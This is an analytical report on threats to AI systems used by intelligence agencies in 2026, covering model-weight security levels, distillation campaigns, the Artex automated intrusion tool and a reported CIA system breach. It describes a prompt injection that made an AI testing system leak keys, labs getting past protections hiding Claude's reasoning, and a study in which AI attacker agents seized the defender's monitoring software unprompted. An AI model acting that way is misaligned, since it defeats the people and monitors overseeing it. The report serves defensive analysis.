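| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-level services | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, with state resources |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable services | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge |

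A lab is at security level 3 if it can probably stop operations up to class 3, and the other levels work the same way. The classes describe operations, so the same foreign service could mount a class 4 operation against one lab and a class 5 operation against another that was a higher priority. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, the RAND team identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

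Level 5 is meant to stop a top state service that has made the weights a priority. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn the level into detailed requirements, claims only that the resulting system "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, says better protection would require the labs to cut their systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and let fewer employees near sensitive information (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). These measures could also slow the companies' research.

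Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives some idea of how hard this is. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to measure how much productivity it would lose. It had not focused on providing the same level of physical security, though it planned to start running models for use in isolated environments soon. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, argues that reaching the top level calls for a national effort.

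### The December 2026 report on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters said it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its questions. The Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, also covers suspected Chinese intrusions into US agencies with an AI hacking tool called Artex. Those intrusions are not evidence that anyone has stolen a lab's weights.

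Rosen supported the rating on the record, telling the newspaper that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. It is not clear from either comment how the assessors reached their rating.

Anthropic disputed the report's account of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). If so, the rating is an informed outside estimate, and the assessors could have missed strong controls or serious weaknesses.

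Anthropic's documents support part of the claim. Its February 2026 risk report says that the protections for its most capable models are designed to stop most non-state attackers. They do not cover state attackers with new attack methods, because stopping those would take more investment than the company had yet made. According to ai.rud.is, the August edition repeats this admission and adds that no frontier developer meets that standard. Anthropic therefore concedes that it falls short of levels 4 and 5, but these statements do not show whether it reaches level 3.

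Differences in how the scales treat insiders may explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale that is easy to confuse with RAND's level 3. ASL-3 does not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as people who have continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND's level 3 requires protection against insider threats. An assessor who applied this requirement strictly could place Anthropic just below level 3 even if its defences against outside criminals were good.

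Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because its computing is spreading across suppliers whose security varies, and because attackers' skills may improve faster than defences. The company also reasons that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as its models become harder to misuse or copy through normal access.

### From the lab to the agency

A lab's security rating applies only partly to an intelligence agency that uses its models. Anthropic's February report says that Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security work, ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from approved networks, and Anthropic did not monitor their use. An assessment of Anthropic's own network provides little evidence of how well those clouds are protected.

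An agency's security depends partly on the lab's, because the lab trains the model before the agency receives it. An intruder who could alter the model during training might pass a hidden fault to every customer, including those on closed networks. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that someone had swapped the model after delivery, but it would not detect a fault already in the approved weights.

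Someone who stole the model's weights could run the model privately and test hundreds of false shipyard articles to see which ones misled it, but would not get the agency's documents or query log. Articles that worked in private might still fail on the agency's platform, which has its own instructions and documents and perhaps a modified model.

Some protections for model weights do little to protect the agency's most sensitive material. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which works for weights because a large model's take up several terabytes. Analysts' questions take up far less space. An analyst who types 20 questions of 200 characters on each of 250 working days produces about one megabyte of text a year. If the limit made copying two terabytes of weights take a year, an intruder could still copy that analyst's questions for the year in about 16 seconds.

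RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* fits this problem better. It covers research knowledge, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and identifies 44 ways to steal it. The fact that an intelligence service is watching the northern shipyard can leak just as easily.

### Reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet

An intelligence agency faces more blame for missing a threat than for warning of one that never materializes, which encourages broad forecasts. It also has reasons not to disclose successful attacks, since the details would embarrass it and show the intruder what the defenders had noticed. These incentives would produce many general warnings and few confirmed cases whether attacks on AI systems were rare or common. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

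AI companies have mixed incentives too. Weak security worries customers and investors, but a story about formidable foreign spies can make a company's models look powerful and its failures look unavoidable. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and advocate of open models, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulators would eliminate open-source competition. International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the rival company Mistral, argued in September 2026 that the debate over AI safety hides negligence in how companies build and release their systems. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument, but he and LeCun could both be right, because a company could exaggerate the threat while neglecting its own security.

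Anthropic's admission that it cannot reliably stop state attackers deserves more weight than its reassurances, because it gives customers a reason to hesitate. The admission is still hard to test. The August report lists ten controls that protect the weights, but the company removed its caveats on six of them from the public version without saying which six. It has a sound reason to hide these details from attackers, but doing so also hides them from customers.

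Outside experts may also benefit from their own recommendations. Nevo helped define level 5 and now proposes a national programme to reach it, while Lahav runs a security company. Most people who know this subject well work in it, so such interests are hard to avoid and a poor reason to dismiss the RAND framework. The greater weakness of the December rating is that the assessors' method and evidence are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which missing protections kept the two labs from a higher level.

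## What AI companies and security firms observe

AI companies and security firms have evidence that most outsiders lack. Google, for example, can see what people type into its Gemini models, and its Mandiant division investigates break-ins at other organisations. These companies have reported many cases of state-linked groups using AI as a tool, but the attacks on AI systems they describe are mostly the work of criminals and commercial rivals.

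### Google's four reports in 2026

Google's Threat Intelligence Group regularly reports on how attackers use and target AI. The February edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) states that Google had not observed any advanced persistent threat (APT) group directly attacking frontier models (the most capable ones) or generative AI products. A more detailed passage limits this finding to 2025 and to groups that Google tracks, so it does not cover attacks by groups Google had not yet identified. Google would also be unlikely to learn of an attack on an intelligence agency's private platform.

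The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) called AI "a high-value target for attacks". The target had changed since Google's assessment three months earlier, so the two do not conflict. Google's example was TeamPCP, a group that attacked AI software and the packages it depends on, then tried to move into victims' wider networks for purposes such as ransomware and extortion. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* quotes Google describing the "AI software ecosystem" as a primary target. That ecosystem includes the programs around a model, which an attacker can exploit without touching the model itself.

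The range of targets had widened further by September, when Google published the year's third edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Coker (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, reports that the rapid adoption of AI coding tools had greatly increased the risk of attacks through software suppliers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, hackers were deliberately targeting proprietary AI models, though their aim was to steal credentials and take over victims' cloud computing. SecurityWeek also mentions UNC6508, a China-linked group that spied on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America.

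The headline findings of the November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concern attackers' use of AI as a tool. According to its title, "agentic threat activity" has crossed "a significant threshold", meaning attackers are handing more of their work to AI agents. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*, reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks. These findings add little about attacks on AI itself.

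The four reports cannot show a trend in APT attacks on AI models from winter to autumn, because their definitions of the target differ. The February statement was about models and AI products, while the later warnings also covered software packages, coding tools and login credentials.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Google's February report found frequent model extraction. In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to make it reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises before users see it. Reasoning is especially useful to someone copying a model because it shows the new model how to work through a problem as well as what to answer. The prompts suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

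Google attributes such campaigns to companies and researchers around the world. In its announcement of the report, Google (2026) calls extraction "a type of corporate espionage".

Anthropic reports extraction on a much larger scale. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes campaigns against the company's Claude models to seven labs based in China, with "high confidence". It defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission. It gives the total number of exchanges with Claude for five of the labs.

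| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that the Alibaba and Moonshot figures cover three full months. On that assumption, DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was smaller. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic gives no totals for the other two labs. It says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own service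 to resell access to American models.

The table's division between labs is approximate. The labs share resellers, so some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The table's figures also cannot be compared with Google's 100,000 prompts, which came from a single campaign against another company's model.

Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records. But it admits, against its own interest, that some of the attempts worked and that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around a protection meant to hide Claude's reasoning.

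A successful copy, like stolen weights, would not include an agency's documents or query log. The shipyard country's service would get answers only to its own questions. Google similarly says that extraction does not typically threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI service. Extraction mainly harms the model's developer.

These campaigns are also weak evidence about state-linked actors, because Anthropic attributes them to companies, and a company based in China is not necessarily an arm of Chinese intelligence.

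Extraction could still help hackers indirectly. Anthropic says its research shows that a model trained on a frontier model's answers can gain dangerous cyber abilities even if those answers contain little about hacking. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Anthropic also says that Zhipu targeted the cyber abilities of American models and gave up on Anthropic's Fable model after its safeguards hindered the effort.

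Anthropic says its investigation of the labs also showed that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic judges was "likely" affiliated with the PLA, had uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek also forwarded requests, including some that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

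An American company could therefore read a probable Chinese military user's questions without breaking into anything. A Western agency's questions could be exposed in the same way if a supplier hosted its model and quietly sent the work to another firm. Running the model on a closed network would prevent this, as long as the agency controls where the questions go.

### Criminals who target AI companies

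The clearest attack on AI systems in Anthropic's September report came from a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. The attacker planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then exposed the keys it held, including keys to models from several providers. The attacker then targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to access an unreleased Claude model, but never succeeded.

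This case shows that planted instructions can make a working commercial system disclose secrets. A spy could exploit the same weakness, but this attacker wanted money and access to a better model.

Black-market prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which summarises Google's September report. A thief can resell the access or use it to run attacks at the account holder's expense.

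Using a stolen account also hides the thief, because the AI company's records identify the account's owner instead. According to Anthropic, one French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political groups entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic also warns that sophistication is no longer a sign that a state is behind an operation, since individuals with AI can now do work that once took a team.

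### How AI enlarges an attacker's capacity

Google reported in February that state-linked groups were using Gemini for ordinary tasks such as research, translation and programming. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona the target was likely to reply to. A North Korean group used it to study jobs and salaries at defence companies in order to pose as a recruiter. At that point Google had seen no breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat.

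By May, Google was reporting more systematic use. The North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether methods of exploiting them worked. Google had also found the first case in which it believed attackers, in this instance criminals, had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Its evidence was that the attackers' program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score.

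Anthropic's September report describes a more advanced state-linked case. The Russian-speaking operator's activity is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The targets included ministries, embassies, and defence and intelligence bodies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products detected the operator's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. AI also helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

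This last ability matters a great deal to a spy agency, which can steal far more than its staff can read. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the potential reward largely unchanged. In espionage, AI may also raise the reward, because a large haul is worth more to a service that can search and translate all of it. In the invented comparison of operations against the landing-ship platform, cutting the cost of a breach from 8 points to 2 would by itself raise its expected gain from 10 to 16.

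The same report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who had built something like the landing-ship platform for themselves. Thirteen AI agents collected material on a schedule, including public US military and government pages. Another program summarised and scored what they found in the style of an intelligence report. Anthropic says the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but two of the operators were undergraduates, and the report does not establish who, if anyone, gave them orders.

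People still made the most important decisions in Anthropic's cases, including which targets to attack. None of the operations depended on a wholly new kind of attack, and in several of the most serious, a person directed every step. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI to varying degrees. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters in a September statement carried by Cybersecurity Dive that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity".

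### Artex

Artex is a free program that lets AI agents carry out much of a network intrusion with little human help. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives the month as August and names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer said Artex was for authorised penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its own systems to find weaknesses.

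Attackers were using Artex by August at the latest. The developer withdrew the original in October and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available. Artex has no model of its own and works with models from many companies. The FBI says attackers mostly connect it to Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and show no obvious safeguards when a user describes the work as security testing.

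Google and Mandiant published defensive guidance in Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) two weeks before the FBI issued its advisory on 13 November. Some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Artex produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which may set off alarms, but defenders have little time to respond.

Known victims include South Korean financial institutions, from which criminals stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack hit customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and gave the attackers a way into more than 2,250 customer environments, though they did not necessarily steal data from all of them. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed this attack to Chinese state-backed actors. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers have also used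 Artex against Japanese companies and that officials have tied it to breaches at the CIA and FBI.

Amazon found China-linked groups using Artex to steal credentials for AI models on a large scale, Greig reports. The groups used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys.

According to the advisory, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet by early November, a figure that came from the security company Censys. It does not measure the number of attackers, because some panels may belong to legitimate testers and careful attackers keep theirs hidden. The FBI also drew on other companies' research, so the advisory and the company reports are not fully independent evidence.

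The advisory appeared during a run of outages that affected Microsoft 365, American air traffic and, a few days later, some internal NSA systems. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reported at the time that no evidence linked any of these outages to Artex. The NSA said its disruption had happened during routine maintenance.

### The limits of telemetry

Google's September report drew on Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of hacking groups and detections on its own platforms, according to CyberInsider. These sources are broad but may miss hackers who use another company's model and attack organisations that do not hire Mandiant.

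Attackers can also avoid monitoring by running a freely available model on their own computers, which leaves no record with the company that made it. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) describes China-linked hackers running AI inside victims' cloud accounts, which gives them free computing power and reduces outside monitoring. Even on its own service, an AI company may not keep the content of every conversation. Anthropic describes one research platform that used a service with no data retention to hide what its users were asking.

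The cases that companies find are unlikely to be typical. Google says it disrupted some campaigns because the attackers made operational security mistakes, so careful groups are probably under-represented. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were especially notable or new, so its finding that AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes can't be used as an estimate for hacking in general.

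For the same reason, the value of a negative finding depends on where a company can look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google would notice half of all direct attacks on its own models but only 2% of attacks on intelligence agencies' private platforms. If there had been five independent attacks on its models, Google would have had only about a 3% chance of missing them all (0.5⁵). If there had been 25 on agencies' platforms, that chance would have been about 60% (0.98²⁵). The February report is thus fairly good evidence that APTs were not often attacking Google's models directly, but almost no evidence about whether they were attacking the agencies' platforms.

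Google announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes its AI Threat Defense product. Google also sells Gemini, so its February statement that no APT had attacked frontier models could reassure customers. These commercial interests are reasons to give more weight to specific cases than to general claims about a growing threat.

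The biggest gap is in classified systems, such as those that run Claude Gov, which companies' ordinary monitoring does not reach. If an intruder read the query log on a closed network, the evidence would probably exist only in the agency's own records.

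## The November 2026 breach of a US open-source intelligence system

In November 2026, officials and others with knowledge of the matter told reporters that hackers had entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other US agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence. Evidence of such intrusions usually stays inside the agency. The breach is the closest public case to an attack on the imaginary landing-ship platform, though it is uncertain whether the real system runs generative AI.

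### Two weeks of reports

The New York Times first reported the breach on 24 November, in an article that The Straits Times reprinted. The article said the CIA and at least two other spy agencies had recently discovered the breach. Two people identified the others as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps. Some of the newspaper's sources believed the hackers had used Artex, the free program that automates much of an intrusion. Investigators did not yet know who the hackers were.

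Other outlets found their own sources within hours. One told Starks that the exposure was limited and that no other systems were at risk. One source confirmed the breach to DiMolfetta, and another said the agencies had resolved it. SecurityWeek's *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026) reports that the Associated Press also had a source but could not establish what the hackers had compromised or who they were. These confirmations may be less independent than they look, because all the sources were anonymous and the same few people could have spoken to several reporters.

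The CIA declined to comment to the Times and CNN, but one of its officials told the Washington Examiner that "there was a disruption to an unclassified network", now resolved, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). An ODNI official said no critical capabilities or classified systems had been disrupted. Neither official is quoted as saying that anyone broke in or that data got out; those claims come from the anonymous sources.

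On 4 December the Times said in a second article that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible", as quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). The Times article linked the same hackers to recent breaches of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country share, and of the Agriculture Department, which had taken its farm payment applications offline. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) notes that by that evening no agency had publicly confirmed who was responsible.

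Many outlets repeated the December claims, but nearly all relied on the same Times article. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report.

The government has disclosed more about the tool than about the victims. In a 30 November alert, also described by IANS, the US cyber defence agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving programs like Artex, including at federal civilian agencies. It named no victims and blamed no country. On 5 December, the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI. The FBI said such campaigns had targeted government and law enforcement since at least October.

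### Facts, claims and gaps

Some public details of the breach come from named officials, and others only from anonymous sources. There is no public information on several of the most important points.

| Question | Public answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Did something happen to an unclassified network? | Yes, a disruption, since resolved | A CIA official's statement |
| Did it affect classified systems? | No | CIA and ODNI officials, and anonymous sources |
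| Did hackers get in and expose data? | Yes, some unclassified data | Anonymous sources, several outlets |
| Which agencies did it affect? | The CIA and ODNI; also the NGA | Anonymous sources; only two people for the NGA |
| Did the hackers use Artex? | Probably | Anonymous sources |
| Who were they? | Most likely a China-linked group | Anonymous officials |
| How did they get in? | Unknown | |
| How long did they have access? | Unknown | |
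| What did they take? | Unknown | |
| Does the system run generative AI? | Unknown | |

Investigators' knowledge of Artex suggests some possible ways in, but none of them is evidence about this case. The FBI advisory of 13 November says the program is good at finding neglected systems at the edge of an organisation, such as portals for partners and suppliers. Constantin adds that it typically tries known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. An open-source intelligence platform has many suppliers and must connect to the internet, so either method could work against one, but so could a stolen password.

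The length of the intrusion limits what the hackers could have learned. In an afternoon on the landing-ship platform they might copy a few files, but over six months they could watch analysts revise their assessments. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA* (2026) places the intrusion in November. The Times's first article says only that the agencies had recently discovered it, not when it began.

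Constantin reports that Joe Lin, who runs the US offensive hacking company Twenty, said that with such tools you're "trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth". That would be consistent with a brief intrusion and limited exposure. But Lin was talking about the tools in general, and a group could use Artex to get in and then have experienced people take over.

Some headlines wrongly described the breached systems as classified. The Jerusalem Post's refers to "classified CIA, FBI systems", but the Reuters text beneath it says only "sensitive networks". The Times described the intelligence system as unclassified, and both official statements say that classified systems were unaffected. The FBI database holds sensitive police records, but no report of the breach describes it as classified. Classified networks are separated from the internet, and nothing in the public record suggests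 that the hackers found a way across that separation.

### Whether the system runs generative AI

The Times describes the breached system as a computer network that searches public, unclassified material for intelligence insights. None of the reports names the system or mentions a language model, a chatbot or AI agents running inside it.

OSIRIS, the CIA's generative AI platform for open-source material, is an obvious candidate for the breached system because agencies across the US intelligence community share it. But these agencies have other open-source tools, and the description would also fit an ordinary search engine with a database of purchased data. If the system was OSIRIS, this would be the first publicly known intrusion into an intelligence agency's generative AI platform. Even then, the hackers might have reached only a user directory or a folder of news articles, without accessing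 the model or the record of its conversations.

The reports therefore provide evidence that hackers used AI as a tool, but not that they targeted it. Artex's role makes the two easy to confuse.

In its notice of 5 December, the FBI warns defenders that attackers can hide prompts in the emails, invoices or customer tickets that an organisation's internal AI tools read, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. It recommends that such tools be unable to change records or settings without a person's approval. The FBI does not connect this warning to the intelligence system.

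### Why an unclassified system matters

Ben Bernstein of Huntress told Starks that "calling this 'unclassified' doesn't make it harmless". Bernstein argued that although the news stories and satellite images are public, what the CIA and ODNI do with them is secret, and noted that analysts' searches reveal priorities and blind spots. Bernstein added that these networks are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet.

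Data bought from vendors can also be highly revealing, especially in combination, according to the Times. A foreign service might be able to buy the same phone-location records, but it would not know which ones the CIA had found worth buying.

There are no reports that the hackers saw anyone's searches. "Some unclassified data" could mean news articles, staff email addresses, purchased records or a complete query log, and the harm would differ enormously. A "limited" exposure could still include the query log, the most harmful of these, if "limited" refers to volume. By the earlier estimate, one analyst's questions for a year fit into about a megabyte, less than many single photographs. A thousand satellite images of ports would contain far more data but might give a foreign government almost no new information.

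### The case against China

On 24 November, two people told the Times that initial signs, including the use of Artex, suggested that China might be behind the breach. By 4 December, officials were "more confident" that China-affiliated hackers were responsible, in a phrase quoted by IANS. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that officials were "quite confident" that these hackers had breached the intelligence system and thought they were "likely" behind the FBI breach as well. "Quite confident" is Inquisitr's paraphrase, in a story produced with AI tools, so the phrase IANS quotes is safer to rely on. But "more confident" means only that confidence had risen, and would be true of an official who had moved from 30% to 50%. Neither phrase corresponds to a level on the official scales.

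YAC News, summarising the Times, lists three kinds of evidence: Artex, other forensic details and the choice of targets. The forensic details may be the strongest part of the case, but the officials did not describe them. Some outside evidence came from SpyCloud, a Texas security company, which examined a server that the hackers appeared to rent and found activity during the Chinese working day.

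Working hours are weak evidence of who carried out the breach. YAC News reports that Microsoft has linked Artex to two groups tied to the Chinese state, two tied to North Korea, and two criminal gangs, one of which operates from Cambodia. Cambodia, China and North Korea are seven, eight and nine hours ahead of Greenwich, so their normal working days largely overlap. An AI agent can also run through the night, so the hours may show only when someone was giving it instructions, and a careful group could time those instructions to mislead investigators.

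The choice of targets points more clearly to a spy service, because an open-source intelligence system holds little that a criminal could sell quickly. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a precedent, in which a group used Artex with models from DeepSeek and another company against high-value targets. According to IANS, CrowdStrike said in October that a China-connected group had used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American think tanks.

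Farm payments fit espionage less well, although a spy service may take whatever it can reach. Officials and researchers also told the Times that so many successful break-ins at once were unusual for Chinese operators, YAC News reports. The officials said AI probably let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. That is plausible, but it would be equally true of anyone else who used the same program.

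### How much Artex proves

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a clue like Artex should count. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before learning which tool the hackers used, an investigator judges from the target that there is a 60% chance a China-linked group was responsible. Suppose also that 70% of China-linked groups carrying out this kind of intrusion use Artex, compared with 35% of everyone else.

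Out of 100 such intrusions, China-linked groups would carry out 60 and use Artex in 42 of them. Others would carry out 40 and use it in 14. That makes 56 intrusions with Artex, 42 of them by China-linked groups, so the probability rises from 60% to 75%:

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.35) = 0.75

A 75% probability counts as "likely" on both the British and American scales. The result depends heavily on how common Artex is among other hackers and on the investigator's starting estimate.

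| Starting probability | China-linked groups using Artex | Others using Artex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 10% | 91% |
| 60% | 70% | 35% | 75% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | 64% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 46% |

The share of other hackers using Artex probably rose throughout the autumn. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a count of Artex control panels exposed to the internet. Fewer than 10 new panels appeared per week in August, but between 900 and 1,300 appeared per week after the developer withdrew the program on 8 October. About 4,200 panels were online in the last week of the count, which ended on 24 November. An English translation appeared on the day of the withdrawal, and programmers had copied it more than 6,900 times by late November.

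The date of the intrusion therefore affects the attribution. In August, use of Artex would have pointed to a fairly small group, many of them probably Chinese speakers. By mid-November, almost anyone could get it. Dakota Cary of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told the Times that China's security services are often among the first hackers to use a better tool. That makes the use of Artex a stronger clue, but mainly if the hackers got in early.

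In the same count, 80% of the panels whose language the researchers could identify had a Chinese interface and 19% had an English one. The original program was in Chinese, so the 80% figure partly measures which version people installed. Many panels belong to researchers and professional testers, and Chinese-speaking criminals use Artex too. The figure therefore doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that a given Artex user works for China.

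Further clues can raise the probability. If activity during Chinese working hours were 1.5 times as common among China-linked groups as among others, the odds in the main example would go from 3 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. This assumes that the two clues are independent. The choice of targets cannot raise the probability further, because the investigator already used it to arrive at the 60%.

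Investigators have to infer the use of Artex from its behaviour because, according to The Hacker News, the program runs on the attacker's server and leaves no copy on the victim's machine. In some intrusions, the label that a program sends when it contacts a website includes the word "artex". The FBI warns that attackers may change or fake these labels, so a group could hide its use of Artex or make another tool look like it.

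### Imitating a known group

Investigators also compare an intruder's habits with those of groups they already know. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could copy those habits. They gave the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructions based on the public profiles of five state-linked groups: three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. The profiles came from ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The AI attackers tried to break into two simulated networks, one corporate and one military, while an AI defender with a 30-minute head start tried to stop them.

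The attackers succeeded in all 10 experiments on the company network. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. The defender stopped them or held them to a stalemate in all 10 experiments on the military network. The paper concludes that imitation by AI fundamentally undermines attribution based on a group's techniques.

The match rates are not enough to support that claim. Many groups use the same common techniques, so an attack that matches one profile at 80% may also match another at 70%. The experiments measured how far the attackers got, how closely they followed their profiles and how soon the defender noticed them, but not whether human investigators would name the wrong group. Investigators can also use rented servers, payment records and intercepted messages, which an AI model cannot forge by reading a public profile.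 Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which developed the AI agents used in the experiments, so they have an interest in showing how capable the agents are.

A different result is more relevant to the CIA case. In 8 of the 10 successful break-ins, the attackers took over the defender's monitoring software and used it to control the network, although none of the profiles told them to. The same model did this while playing different groups. If real hackers use Artex and a few popular models to carry out their intrusions, those intrusions may come to look alike without anyone trying to deceive. In the Bayes example, finding a technique equally common among China-linked groups and everyone else would leave the probability at 60%.

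### China's response and an earlier accusation

China routinely denies hacking accusations. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, told the Times that Beijing opposes "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China", and called for international rules on AI and cybersecurity. As quoted, Liu rejected the accusation in general terms and did not discuss the intelligence system. His response is weak evidence about whether China was responsible, since a government would probably say the same whether or not it was guilty.

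Some American accusations are much more detailed than this one. *U.S. Says Chinese Hackers Targeted Senate, NASA, Hospitals, and More* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that the FBI filed an affidavit in August 2026 alleging a string of Chinese hacking operations since 2018. YAC News reports that the Justice Department named a contractor in Nanjing and said it ran hacking platforms for China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. But the department had to correct its announcement, because the contractor's tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve without breaching them.

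No named official, document or company backs the November accusation. The officials did not say whether "China-affiliated" meant intelligence officers, soldiers or a private contractor. A secret intercept may justify their growing confidence. On the public evidence, a China-linked group is the most likely culprit, but by a smaller margin than many headlines suggest.

### What one case can show

If the anonymous accounts are right, the breach shows that hackers can get into an internet-connected system that US spy agencies use for open-source analysis. But one breach is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many others failed or went unnoticed. The invented 12% chance of breaching the landing-ship platform could still be far too high or far too low.

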